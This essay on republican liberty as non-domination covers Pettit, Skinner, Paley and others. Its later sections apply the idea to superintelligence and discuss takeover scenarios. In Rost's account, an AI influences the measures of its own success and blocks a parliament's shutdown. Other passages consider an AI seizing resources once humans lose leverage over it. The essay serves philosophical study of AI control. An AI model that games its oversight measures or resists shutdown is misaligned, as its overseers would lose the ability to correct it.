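Others are less sure that the idea's disappearance was a loss, or that Skinner would like the results of its return. Wootton says that Skinner misses the most obvious example of its relevance today, "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union in Britain's 2016 referendum. Skinner wanted a second referendum to reverse the vote to leave. Wootton also mentions the argument that the idea's most important modern expression is *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek's attack on economic planning. Moyn (2025) complains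 that Skinner has never shown much interest in what freedom is for.

### If the history is wrong

The history does matter to the philosophy in one way. Most English-speaking readers today find it natural to say that people are free when nobody interferes with them. If this view won only because it suited governments, it could still be true, but the fact that it now seems natural is no evidence that it is. If it won because critics found real faults in the neo-Roman alternative, its success counts slightly in its favour.

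The rest of the dispute does not depend on who prevailed in 1750 or why. Worden remarked that Skinner's two theories might well emerge if someone could question all these writers about liberty in "some timeless seminar". He meant this as a criticism of Skinner as a historian, and as such it is fair. But Hobbes and Sidney both claimed to say what liberty is everywhere, not only in England. Halldenius similarly says that philosophers take part in the battles of their time but usually aim beyond them. Sidney claims in the *Discourses* that a man who serves the gentlest master is a slave, and readers can ask if that is true without settling whether Sidney belonged to a school.

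Alexander thinks the historians' account is unsound. He argues that Skinner's writers described what liberty ought to be, whereas Hobbes described what it is, namely the experience of not being interfered with here and now. More research into eighteenth-century sermons could not settle that objection. Sidney would have denied that he was describing an ideal. In Rome, whether a man was a slave was a question of fact, and he could be one even if nobody had ever given him an order.

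## Does power that is never used take away freedom?

A Roman court could decide whether a man was a slave by finding out whether anyone owned him. Nobody owns a king's subject or an employer's worker, so anyone who calls them unfree needs another test. Pettit proposed one in *Republicanism* (1997). By his definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

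On this definition, unused power is enough for domination. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, says that people interfere with a choice when they remove one of its options, penalize one, or mislead the chooser about one. Offering a reward is not interference, because the chooser can turn it down and keep every option he had before.

The definition also allows for partial domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. The employer dominates the worker's choice of whether to speak out, though perhaps not his choice of where to live or whom to marry. This helps with the case of the king who can imprison at will but cannot tax, which fitted badly into Sidney's division between free men and slaves.

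At first Pettit called a power arbitrary when nothing forced its holder to take account of the interests of the people under it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points out that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". By the newer test, a person escapes domination only if he controls the power another holds over him, so that it can be used only on his terms. Simpson gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until at least 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him on his own instructions and does not dominate him. She would dominate him if she made him wait because he had annoyed her, or because she thought it would do him good.

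The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a foreign power forces a king to look after his subjects' interests. By the earlier test he does not dominate them, but by the later one he does, because they do not control him. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that philosophers who hold this view, who call themselves republicans, still disagree about who must control a powerful person but agree that the person's own kindness is not enough.

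Pettit wants people to have enough protection in their basic liberties, such as speech, movement and choice of work, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test. It does not require complete protection, which no law can provide. The test depends on whether people have good reason to fear or defer to others, not on how they feel, so a timid man who is afraid of everyone may still pass it.

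### The doorkeeper

Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes negative liberty as the number of doors open to a person. Pettit uses the comparison to argue first against Hobbes and then against Berlin.

Hobbes defines a free man as one who is not hindered from doing what he has a will to do. By this definition, a prisoner who wants to leave is unfree. But if he learns to enjoy prison life and stops wanting to leave, he becomes free while still in his cell, because nothing hinders him from doing what he wants. Berlin thought this absurd. He concluded that a person is free only if all the doors are open, including those he has no wish to go through.

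Pettit then adds a doorkeeper, who leaves every door open but can shut any of them when he likes. If being free only means that the doors are open, a person can make himself free by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving them open. Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's liberation. In a 2011 article that Simpson quotes, Pettit says that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". A free person's doors must stay open whatever he wants to do and whatever anyone else wants him to do, which requires that there be no doorkeeper.

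The example of the prisoner is a problem for Hobbes's wording but not for most of his case. Pettit himself says that a better version of Hobbes's theory would count obstacles to any option, whether or not the person wants it. Under that version, Hobbes could still say that a king who leaves his subjects alone has blocked none of their options.

The argument from flattery is weaker than it looks, because the flatterer has changed something outside his own mind. A prisoner who is content with his cell is still locked in, but one who charms the jailer into unlocking the door and walks out is at liberty. He may have no assurance that the jailer will not fetch him back, but that is a separate complaint from being locked up.

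Having to flatter the powerful can also reduce people's freedom on a view like Hobbes's. Suppose the doorkeeper keeps the doors open only for people who bow to him. Each person can go through or refuse to bow, but not both. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who hold that only prevention makes people unfree, count combinations of actions as well as single ones. On their view, people who can no longer go through without bowing have lost some overall freedom. This explains much of what Milton hated about royal courts without any appeal to unused power.

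But it does not explain what Sidney's slave is missing. His master is the best and gentlest man in the world, and would let him do as he likes whether he was rude or polite. Carter and Kramer would say that this slave has lost little or no freedom, while Pettit would say that he is unfree.

### Liberty or its safeguard?

In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), Paley argued that the definitions of liberty popular with Price and his friends, which resemble Pettit's, describe the safeguards of liberty, not liberty itself. For Paley, people have civil liberty when the law restrains them only for the public good. Consenting to their own laws helps protect that liberty, because a government that needs their consent is less likely to restrain them without good reason. Paley therefore accepted that people would be just as free under a despot who was as likely as an elected assembly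 to look after their welfare.

On this view, the neo-Roman writers confused having liberty with being sure of keeping it. Subjects are less secure in their freedom when an absolute sovereign could take it away, but they are no less free unless the sovereign does so.

Pettit answers that another person's power over someone is already part of that person's situation, whatever happens later. People under such a power can worry about how likely its holder is to use it and about the fact that he has it, and the second worry remains however unlikely he is to use it. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies in the blood, which make a person immune to a disease just by being present, even if he is never exposed to it.

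Paley could accept the comparison between protection from a master and immunity to a disease. A man's immunity is a present fact about his body, but he wants it because he wants to stay healthy. A neighbour who has no antibodies but never catches the disease is just as healthy. Protection from a master could likewise be real, present and valuable and still be only a safeguard of freedom.

Ownership is a better comparison for Pettit's purpose. Suppose that one family lives for thirty years in a house whose owner could turn them out at any time, and another family spends the same thirty years in a house of its own. Both have had the same use of a house, but the first family did not own its house at all, even insecurely, because nobody owns what another person may take back whenever he pleases. The neo-Roman writers thought of freedom as something like owning a house, whereas Paley thought of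 it as something like living in one. The comparison shows that the neo-Roman writers were not simply confusing freedom with its protection, though it cannot show who was right.

### Counting the open doors

Carter and Kramer's view resembles Paley's but is more exact. They hold that a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to him and how likely it is that nobody will prevent them. On this view, unused power reduces freedom to the extent that it makes interference likely. They can therefore say that a slave is unfree on a day when his master happens to leave him alone, provided there was a fair chance that the master would have stopped him.

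An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from Pettit's view. A slave with a gentle master has ten choices to make, such as whom to marry, what trade to follow and where to go on market day. The master has a 1 per cent chance of blocking each choice, independently of the others, so the chance that all ten stay open is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. A man in the next village has no master, but his unruly neighbours have a 2 per cent chance of blocking each of the same choices. The chance that all ten stay open to him is about 82 per cent, so on this view the slave is freer than the man without a master.

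The 1 per cent chance of being blocked has to hold for whatever the slave tries to do. If his master is gentle only because the slave has never tried to leave, the chance that he would block that choice is close to 100 per cent, and the slave scores much lower for freedom. Most real slaves would score very badly for this reason. In the rare case where the chance is 1 per cent for every choice, Carter and Kramer accept that the slave can be freer than a man with no master. They can add that slavery is unjust even when it leaves someone's options open. A neo-Roman would reply that an account with this result must be measuring something other than freedom.

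The result also depends on treating the ten choices as independent, which suits a crowd of neighbours better than one master. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the master turns nasty and blocks all ten choices, and that otherwise he blocks none. The chance that all ten stay open rises to 99 per cent. But the slave now has a 1 per cent chance of losing all ten, while the chance for his neighbour in the next village is practically zero. Someone who cares most about avoiding disaster could therefore prefer the villager's position on grounds of probability alone. This part of the neo-Roman argument from risk holds even against a mild master, because all the slave's choices depend on one person's mood.

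Lovett and Pettit also use probabilities, but they ask how likely it is that people would be left alone if someone powerful turned against them. They want that probability to be as high as possible, however unlikely the hostility is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the master and the neighbours all become hostile. The master can block whatever he likes, so the slave has no chance of keeping all ten choices. The constables and courts stop the neighbours nine times out of ten, so the villager has about a 35 per cent chance of keeping all ten of his. By this measure, the villager is much freer than the slave.

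The two sides disagree about whether a measure of freedom should allow for how unlikely a master is to turn hostile. Carter and Kramer allow for it. The neo-Roman refuses, because a slave who scores well on such a measure thanks to his master's good nature still has his options only with his master's permission. This reason is consistent, but it would not persuade Paley, who denied that needing another's permission is a loss of liberty.

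Paley complained that the idea of liberty as the absence of domination is all or nothing, and Pettit replies that domination comes in degrees. It varies with how long the power lasts, whether its holder uses it, what kinds of interference it allows, how difficult or dangerous it is to interfere, and how much the holder likes intruding on people. A master who hates interfering therefore has somewhat less ability to interfere, and dominates his slave somewhat less, than one who enjoys it.

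Sidney would not have admitted this, and it is awkward for Pettit too. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that something inside the powerful person, such as a phobia, can prevent domination if it disables him. But some people have a horror of cruelty that works much like a phobia. A master with such a horror would seem to be unable to whip his slave, just as a man afraid of heights may be unable to walk a tightrope. Pettit can reply that few masters are like that, and that the slave could not be sure that his was. But this is the argument from risk again. On Pettit's own account, the less capable of cruelty a master is, the less clear it is that he dominates anyone.

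### A general with missiles

If power alone makes people unfree, too many people may count as unfree. In 2003 the philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. He never fired one, and the people he could have killed had never heard of him. Gaus granted that he himself had been slightly less secure than he thought, but found it hard to believe that he became freer when the general gave the missiles up. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson made a similar objection in *Freedom from Fear* (2007).

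In his earlier work, Lovett said that domination exists only between people who have to take account of one another when they decide what to do. This offers a possible answer, since nobody was taking account of the general. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects it because people can be at someone's mercy without knowing it. Bryan instead accepts that the general made people less free and denies that this is absurd.

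Republicans want freedom to be robust, meaning that people should keep it when circumstances change, and especially when other people's wishes change. Bryan counts only changes in which somebody intends to interfere, which excludes earthquakes, and in which the interference threatens a person's standing as a citizen. The change must also be reasonably close to the world as it is, which rules out new laws of nature or a different human psychology. Within these limits, Bryan treats robustness as a test of institutions. If a retired officer can keep nuclear missiles as a hobby, governments are failing to track old weapons or to enforce their own laws, and they can address both problems.

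Bryan gives the same answer about OPEC, the group of oil-producing countries. The political theorist Paul Sagar thought it implausible that everyone is less free because OPEC might suddenly raise its prices. Bryan replies that freedom from domination may require radical changes to the world economy.

This is sensible advice about missiles, but someone who cared only about security could give it too. It does not show that Gaus was wrong to describe his loss as a little security. Bryan also admits that the more the rules against distant threats settle in advance, the less citizens can decide. This is a problem for republicans, who think that citizens must control their state if it is not to dominate them.

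### Three kind masters

Hobbes observed that even the weakest man can kill the strongest by "confederacy with others". Simpson uses this remark to argue that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense.

Simpson imagines three masters who share a slave. None is strong enough on his own to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In the first version, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help. Simpson thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because he can do what he likes only as long as both of the others keep refusing. In the second version, all three masters are kind. This differs from the first only in what one master wants, and on Pettit's view a master's kindness does not make anyone free. The slave would still be wise to stay on good terms with all three.

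Simpson's second case is more realistic. A Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable in Indian villages, draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose that every villager has come to reject the caste system, and he no longer thinks about danger. Only their convictions keep the villagers from attacking him together, and Pettit holds that convictions are not a sufficient check on power. The same is true of everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, since enough of the others could always combine against them.

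Pettit cannot simply deny that unorganised people have powers together that none of them has alone, because his theory needs such powers. The state protects citizens from each other, but only their ability to resist it stops it from dominating them, and no citizen could carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares them to holiday-makers on a beach who have the power to save a swimmer by forming a human chain, even before anyone has linked arms. If citizens cannot combine against their government, it dominates them all. If they can, they can presumably also combine against any one of their neighbours. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on citizens' own virtue, which Pettit's theory does not allow.

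Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has a power only when its members are in a position to use it. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people. Any two of these residents could attack her successfully. But even if two of them want to, they cannot act until each knows that the other wants to and both know where and when to meet. This is hard to find out, because anyone who asks around for help with an attack is likely to horrify somebody. Until they find out, they might become a threat to her but are not yet one.

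Some groups still count as dominating under this reply. In the American South of the early twentieth century, a black man might walk into a café where everybody knew that if one white customer told him to leave, the others would help throw him out. Lovett and Pettit say those customers dominated him even if none of them did anything.

They therefore deny that citizens who could resist a lawless government could just as easily turn on a neighbour. People used to defending the constitution would probably oppose anyone who tried to organise such an attack. Pettit compares these citizens to drivers, who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road. Those rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists together.

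The answer works well for a runner whom nobody has reason to single out, but less well for an unpopular minority, or for an olive grower whose neighbours sit in the assembly and can vote to take his trees, because an assembly does have a plan for acting together. Pettit wants courts, elections and protest to limit what such a body can do. He also proposes that a citizen who loses, such as one whose government builds a prison behind his house, should have good reason to think he was unlucky and not the victim of the authorities' hostility. Many minorities have lived in democracies that did not meet this demanding standard, but it is possible to meet, so Simpson has not shown that nobody can be free.

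The reply has two drawbacks, both of which Lovett and Pettit accept. First, the three kind masters may not dominate their slave if it has never occurred to them that they could act together. Second, the slave may still have good reason to fear the masters and defer to them, since one conversation would give them the power they lack. But Pettit had treated the need to flatter people as a sign of being unfree, and in this case the slave needs to flatter masters who do not dominate him.

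The other drawback of Pettit's account is that it departs from Roman law. Pettit says that someone can be under another's power without knowing it, but that nobody can dominate another person without knowing that he has the power to interfere. In Roman law, a runaway slave's son who grew up on a remote farm believing himself free was a slave all along. On Pettit's account, the heirs of his mother's owner do not dominate him until they find out that he exists, so he would lose his freedom when they found out, even though nothing on the farm had changed.

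### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny shares much of the republicans' unease about masters but thinks they have misdescribed what is wrong with having one. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to being beneath another person in a hierarchy, which he calls subordination. According to Pettit, Kolodny traces this dislike to the pecking orders of other social animals. A person can be subordinate because someone has power over him, because others have more power than he does over third parties, or because others get more respect for no good reason.

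As Pettit reads him, Kolodny does not think that power alone creates subordination. Either the stronger person has to use, welcome or exploit his power, for example by accepting gifts meant to placate him, or the weaker person has to submit to it, perhaps by feeling afraid, or grateful that it has not been used. Even then, Kolodny finds the relationship less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to leave. He also thinks that only a human being can be anyone's superior, because it makes no sense to rank a person below a state or a company.

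Gaus's general is an easy case for Kolodny's account. The general had power over millions of people, but they had no relationship with him, so he was not their superior. Kolodny also objects that republicans worry about what might happen in some other possible world, whereas subordination exists in this one.

Pettit answers by distinguishing people who can already hurt you from people who might become able to. The general had the power to launch his missiles in the 1990s, even though he never used it. Pettit says that republicans object to such existing powers however unlikely their use, but worry about powers that do not yet exist only to the extent that they are likely to arise.

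He then turns to Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the law and customs of the time. If Torvald is entirely well-meaning and even regrets his power, someone who objects only to subordination must consider Nora's problem solved, although Torvald could still do everything the law allows. Pettit thinks a republican has a much better reason to change the law. Kolodny's account also has an unpleasant consequence for the weak, since Nora is partly to blame for her continued subordination if she could end it by refusing to be submissive.

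Pettit is right about Nora. Most people would think that she still had something to complain of, whatever Torvald felt about it, and if Kolodny has to deny this, his account leaves something out. But other cases favour Kolodny. Suppose two trappers share a cabin a week's walk from any court, and either could kill the other in his sleep. Neither has any control over what the other does at night, so by Pettit's definition each seems to dominate the other. Yet neither is anybody's servant, and it seems more natural to say that they are both in danger than that they are both unfree. The cabin has no master, someone who has power over another person and is not equally in that person's power. This inequality was probably part of what made slavery seem so degrading to the neo-Roman writers, and Pettit's definition does not include it.

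Kolodny's restriction to human superiors is harder to defend. Price and the American colonists complained of being subject to Parliament, an assembly. Kolodny would have to say that their real complaint was against the members of Parliament, or the people who elected them. That was part of their complaint, since the colonists resented having no vote when other men did. But they would hardly have been satisfied if Parliament had taken the vote away from everyone and gone on ruling them as before.

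### Is the argument only about a word?

Hobbes could agree with much of this and still deny that it had anything to do with freedom. He could say that the gentle master's slave is insecure, ranks below his master and has nobody to appeal to, but is free to do whatever his master lets him do.

This reply is easier to make against Pettit than against Sidney. Pettit says that Hobbes, Berlin and republicans all use the word "freedom" in ways that more or less fit ordinary speech. He prefers the republican theory because it picks out something that is more important and requires more of a state. Sidney thought that anyone who called the gentle master's slave free had got a fact wrong, whereas Pettit claims that such a person is using a less useful idea.

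If the master is certain never to interfere and nobody expects the slave to be servile, the arguments from risk and from flattery do not apply. The remaining question is what the slave lacks and how much that matters.

The slave still lacks the right to complain. If a neighbour stops a free man on the road, the free man can say that the neighbour has wronged him and demand that a court put it right. If the slave's master stopped him on the same road, the slave could say only that he was disappointed. This difference exists even when nobody is stopped. It is also the best answer to Paley, since such a right does more than make an unpleasant event less likely. Slaves and subjects have good reason to want it even under the kindest master or ruler. Paley could agree with all of that and still say that the right is something other than liberty, and neither Pettit nor anyone else has refuted him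 on this narrower point.

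## What does the neo-Roman argument imply for humans under a superintelligence?

Sidney imagined "the best and gentlest man in the world" for the sake of argument. Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence hope to build something like him. They think AI may one day become a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and they want it to be kind.

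Suppose a superintelligence can override any choice a human makes. It could stop a wedding, empty a bank account or dissolve a parliament, and nobody could prevent it. But it almost never interferes. People marry, trade, vote and quarrel as they do now, and most live their whole lives without it getting in their way. No such system exists, and nobody knows whether one ever will.

### Pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if we were lucky the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak liked the idea, saying in 2015 that we want to be the family pet "and be taken care of all the time" (Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*). The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owner were kind.

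Sparrow argues that humans would not be free even under a friendly superintelligence. He is responding to people who think the main problem with superintelligence is how to make it friendly. He uses Pettit's definition of domination, on which someone with power over others dominates them even without using it. A friendly superintelligence might interfere with us only for our own good, but so might a benevolent dictator, and a dictator's subjects are not free.

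Sparrow then considers a more modest superintelligence, which asks people what they want and carries it out, like a good civil servant. He thinks a government can have power over free people if it justifies its actions in terms they accept, and if they can stop it when they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might listen just as carefully, but people would be its pets, because they could not overthrow it and so could not make it listen.

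Sparrow applies Sidney's argument to a superintelligence instead of a human master, and supports it with an assumption his opponents make. They want a superintelligence to be friendly because they expect it to defeat any attempt to restrain it. Its friendliness would matter much less if people could restrain it. But if they cannot, they depend on its good will, which is what the neo-Roman writers meant by slavery.

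Sparrow also expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. People would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might react. They would fail Pettit's eyeball test because no human could look it in the eye as an equal. Sparrow says that many women and many employees already know what it is like to keep guessing the wishes of someone who could make trouble for them.

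It is less certain that people would become servile under a superintelligence. Milton's courtiers bowed because bowing worked on kings. A superintelligence might see through flattery and be too kind to mind its absence, in which case nobody would gain anything by flattering it. People might not know that, and might bow anyway. But if the superintelligence interfered so rarely that people forgot about it, they would have no reason to cringe, and Sparrow would have only the argument from status left.

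He concludes that research that might lead to a superintelligence should stop. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people ought to agree to become pets, but says they should see this as a threat, not something to look forward to. He suggests that so few writers on friendly AI have noticed the problem because most people now think of freedom as the absence of interference, and because technology fortunes pay for much of the work on friendly AI. These reasons may explain the oversight, but they are not evidence that his objection is right.

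### Can a machine be a master?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers in Pettit's tradition tend to hold that only agents can dominate anyone, although a group of people may count as an agent. On this view, a flood can ruin a farmer without dominating him. Sparrow's argument therefore requires a superintelligence to have something like a will of its own.

Sparrow argues that building a superintelligence that cannot want to harm people would not keep them free, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. To keep people free, its design would have to make acting against them impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and he is not sure that a system with fixed limits on its desires would be an agent at all.

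Luck answers this last doubt well by pointing out that most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. But if a superintelligence can also have fixed limits and be an agent, Sparrow has to deal with the harder case of one that is truly unable to turn on people. Pettit accepts that a phobia can prevent a person from dominating anyone if it really disables him. Such a superintelligence would likewise seem to lack the power to turn on people, just as a man with no legs lacks the power to kick. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. His better point is that, in practice, if the designers permanently built in a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for people, nobody could correct it afterwards.

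Somebody would also have to choose the limits. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when an AI's built-in values coerce people, the main coercer is the person or organisation that chose those values, and the AI is only the means. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If such a system faithfully pursued its human controllers' goals, those people would have more power than anyone has ever had, and probably no human can be trusted with that much.

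A company or government in command of an obedient superintelligence would be a familiar kind of absolute sovereign, with much greater military power. Parker or Sidney would have found this case easier than Sparrow's. Everyone else would live at the will of the people giving the orders, so making a superintelligence obedient frees at most the people it obeys.

### Would the same argument count against God?

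Luck accepts that Sparrow's conclusion would be important if it were true. He compares building a superintelligence with boarding a plane. Most people fly although planes sometimes crash, because the best outcome is a safe arrival and the odds are good. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that all the passengers survived after several terrible days, nobody would need to know the odds of a crash to decide against boarding. Likewise, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we could decide against building one without knowing how likely an unfriendly one is.

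Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in four lines:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the superintelligence. This God only has to be at least as powerful, knowing and good as a friendly superintelligence, and may never have intervened in the world. Luck goes through Sparrow's reasons one at a time and finds that each applies to God too. God could still interfere with any human choice, nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal, and humans have no more control over God's goodness than over a dictator's. So anyone who accepts the argument should hope that there is no God.

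People who hope that God exists, whether or not they believe it, must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck suggests rejecting the first. He thinks we should want to be free, but should also want something to be able to dominate us for the right reasons. He calls a person "optimally free" if he has as much freedom as he can have while something exists that could interfere with him, but would do so only when that was right.

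A reader who does not want God to exist can accept the conclusion about God and keep all of Sparrow's premises. Milton and Sidney, as Christians, could not have done that. Sidney took it for granted that a servant owed obedience to God before his master. Hobbes did not have this problem, because he derived God's right to rule from irresistible power. Milton and Sidney's own argument from status rules out the reply that nobody need fear God because his will is perfectly good. They would have needed another difference between God and a king, perhaps that God made us. Luck's version of the argument shows that Pettit's definition does not supply one.

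Luck also supports his change to the first premise with two imagined futures. In both, humans use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and gradually become decadent. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they decide to attack every civilisation in the galaxy that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, it can act against them, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the superintelligence dominates us in it.

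Almost everyone would agree that the second future is better. But the neo-Roman writers accepted restraint by laws the people made themselves, and they never thought that a free people must be able to massacre its neighbours. While humans were still decent, they could have told the superintelligence to block any unprovoked attack, much as Simpson's drinker gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet. The superintelligence would then be interfering on their own instructions.

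This reply works until their corrupted descendants try to cancel the instruction. Either they can cancel it and the attack goes ahead, or they cannot and they live under a power they do not control. Luck has therefore found a real conflict, because a people's control over the power that rules them can endanger everyone else. When the danger is this great, most of us would give up the control.

Luck takes a gentler example from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children. Preventing every misuse of parental power would require watching families so closely that children would lose the care and intimacy they need. He uses the example only to show that domination can be permissible, not to claim that adults are like children and need a guardian.

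Parents' power also has two limits that a superintelligence's would lack. It ends when children grow up, and until then a court can remove them from a cruel parent. A superintelligence would be more like a Roman father, whose power over his son lasted until the father died. But even the son could expect to outlive his father and become his own master, which humans under a superintelligence could not expect.

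Luck grants that people under a friendly superintelligence would have less freedom, so he does not refute the claim that they would be unfree. He denies that this would make the superintelligence bad, as long as it was the right kind of agent. His examples support the weaker claim that the loss of freedom may be worth bearing. Gheaus wants families to involve as little domination as possible, which would make no sense unless domination was bad even in a good family. Sidney had already conceded as much about life under a good master.

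So Luck's reply weakens Sparrow's conclusion about research more than his claim about freedom. For that conclusion, Sparrow has to show that the loss of freedom outweighs any benefits of a friendly superintelligence, which could include curing most diseases. He says the benefits would need to be spectacular, but supporters of superintelligence expect them to be. However, Luck's reply depends on the superintelligence having the right motives, and he says he is not confident that it would. People would have to decide whether to build it before they could find out, which is the same objection Milton made to trusting a king.

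### Laws that nobody can enforce

The neo-Roman remedy for absolute kings was to give the final say to laws and assemblies. The obvious equivalent for a superintelligence is a constitution. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether this could work under favorable conditions. Rost imagines a superintelligence that is trying to do its only job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human governments decide everything else. They may suspend or abolish the superintelligence, and its authority expires unless they renew it.

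Rost compares this arrangement with a central bank. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but they have economists of their own. They can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and replace him. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. For example, if the bank is secretive about its reasoning, legislators can still replace its governor.

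Rost argues that these checks would all fail together under a superintelligence, because each relies on overseers who can judge its work for themselves. The superintelligence might explain a decision fully and honestly in terms that no human could follow. It would understand the measures of its success better than the people using them, so it could influence those measures. A parliament might still have the legal right to shut it down, but that right would be useless if the superintelligence could block the shutdown.

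When an institution dominates people, republicans tell them to reform it by limiting its powers, improving oversight and replacing officials. Rost says this prescription "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability between humans and the superintelligence. The gap would remain after any reform.

In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He could have kept full authority for six months, but he resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks such limits held because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens, lived among them and would have suffered if he had tried to stay in power, none of which would be true of a superintelligence.

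Humans might also vote their power away. Rost describes a legislature that sees how well the superintelligence does its first job and sensibly gives it a second, then a third. Each vote is democratic, but the legislature ends up with little left to do. Sidney would have compared it to the biblical servant who accepts bondage for life by letting his master nail his ear to the post.

One objection to Rost's conclusion is that it was inevitable, because his tests come from republican and democratic theory and something that no human can understand or control was bound to fail them. He answers that the tests are not rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is a fair defence of the tests, but it would not persuade Paley, who thought that people could be free under a ruler they did not control. Rost also admits that part of his case depends on how a superintelligence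 would think. If its reasoning were merely hidden, engineers might find ways to reveal it, and overseers could then judge the superintelligence as they judge a bank. His argument is strongest if humans could not follow its reasoning even if they could see all of it.

### Who would need whom?

Harrington thought that rulers keep their promises only to people they depend on, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a modern version of his argument. States have always had some interest in their own survival, but their need for their people limited how badly they could treat them. A state that ran on AI would not have this reason for restraint. Its laws might also become too complicated for any human to understand, and then Harrington's olive grower could not tell whether he had a legal case.

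Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, mathematically models an AI's need for people. In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to maintain the labour and institutions it relies on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction, θ (theta), of the full amount. θ measures how independent of humans the AI is. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it does not need them.

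Suppose the AI does not care about people at all. Let *x* be the share of resources that humans need to live as well as they did before AI, and assume that this share is also enough to keep them productive. Then θ must be less than 1 − *x* for any division of resources to leave both sides better off than they would be without each other.

For example, suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that a fifth of them would give people their old standard of living. If humans get that fifth, the AI has four-fifths left. An AI that could produce more than four-fifths of its full output with all the resources and no human help would gain by taking everything. If it needed no human help at all, humans could hope to keep their fifth only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its potential output in a conflict.

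Mohseni concludes that once humans have lost both kinds of leverage, being useful and being dangerous, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that humans will lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable. The model also measures how well off people are, not how free they are, but leverage matters to freedom as well. As with the two trappers who share a cabin, neither side is the other's master while each can badly hurt the other. If humans lose that ability and the AI keeps it, the AI becomes their master.

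*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. A superintelligence that needed zinc from human mines would have reason not to rob the miners, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Even if it enslaved them, it would gain by leaving them enough to work well. The paper makes an exception for a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans, though humans might still be able to bribe it if a bargain were easy enough to agree on and enforce.

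Sidney's grazier feeds his herd well because it serves his own interest. A superintelligence that treated people well for the same reason would make them safer, but it would not make them free. A bribe would not make them free either, since they could not enforce a bargain against something they could not overpower.

Rost suggests a different check, in which several superintelligences with different goals restrain one another. This resembles Harrington's two girls with a cake, except that the girls were sharing it between themselves, whereas the superintelligences would be asked to divide it fairly for humans. Humans would also be like Simpson's slave with three masters. Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson that strangers find it hard to combine, but superintelligences might find it easy. Several would probably be safer than one, but people would still depend on the superintelligences failing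 to agree.

### Rule by machines without a will

Some philosophers think that automation could make people freer. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the fact that laws do not apply themselves. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has to decide what is reasonable, and courts often defer to him. Even if the officer is honest, the person he stops is to some extent at his mercy. A camera that photographs every car that passes a red light has no such discretion, so whether a driver is photographed does not depend on anyone's mood or on how polite the driver is.

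Sparks and Jayaram conclude that people who value freedom from arbitrary power should want machines to take over many official decisions. An automated system has no will, so it cannot dominate anyone, and it applies the same rule to everybody. A machine that released every prisoner held without a stated cause would have released the prisoner of 1627, whom the judges kept in prison.

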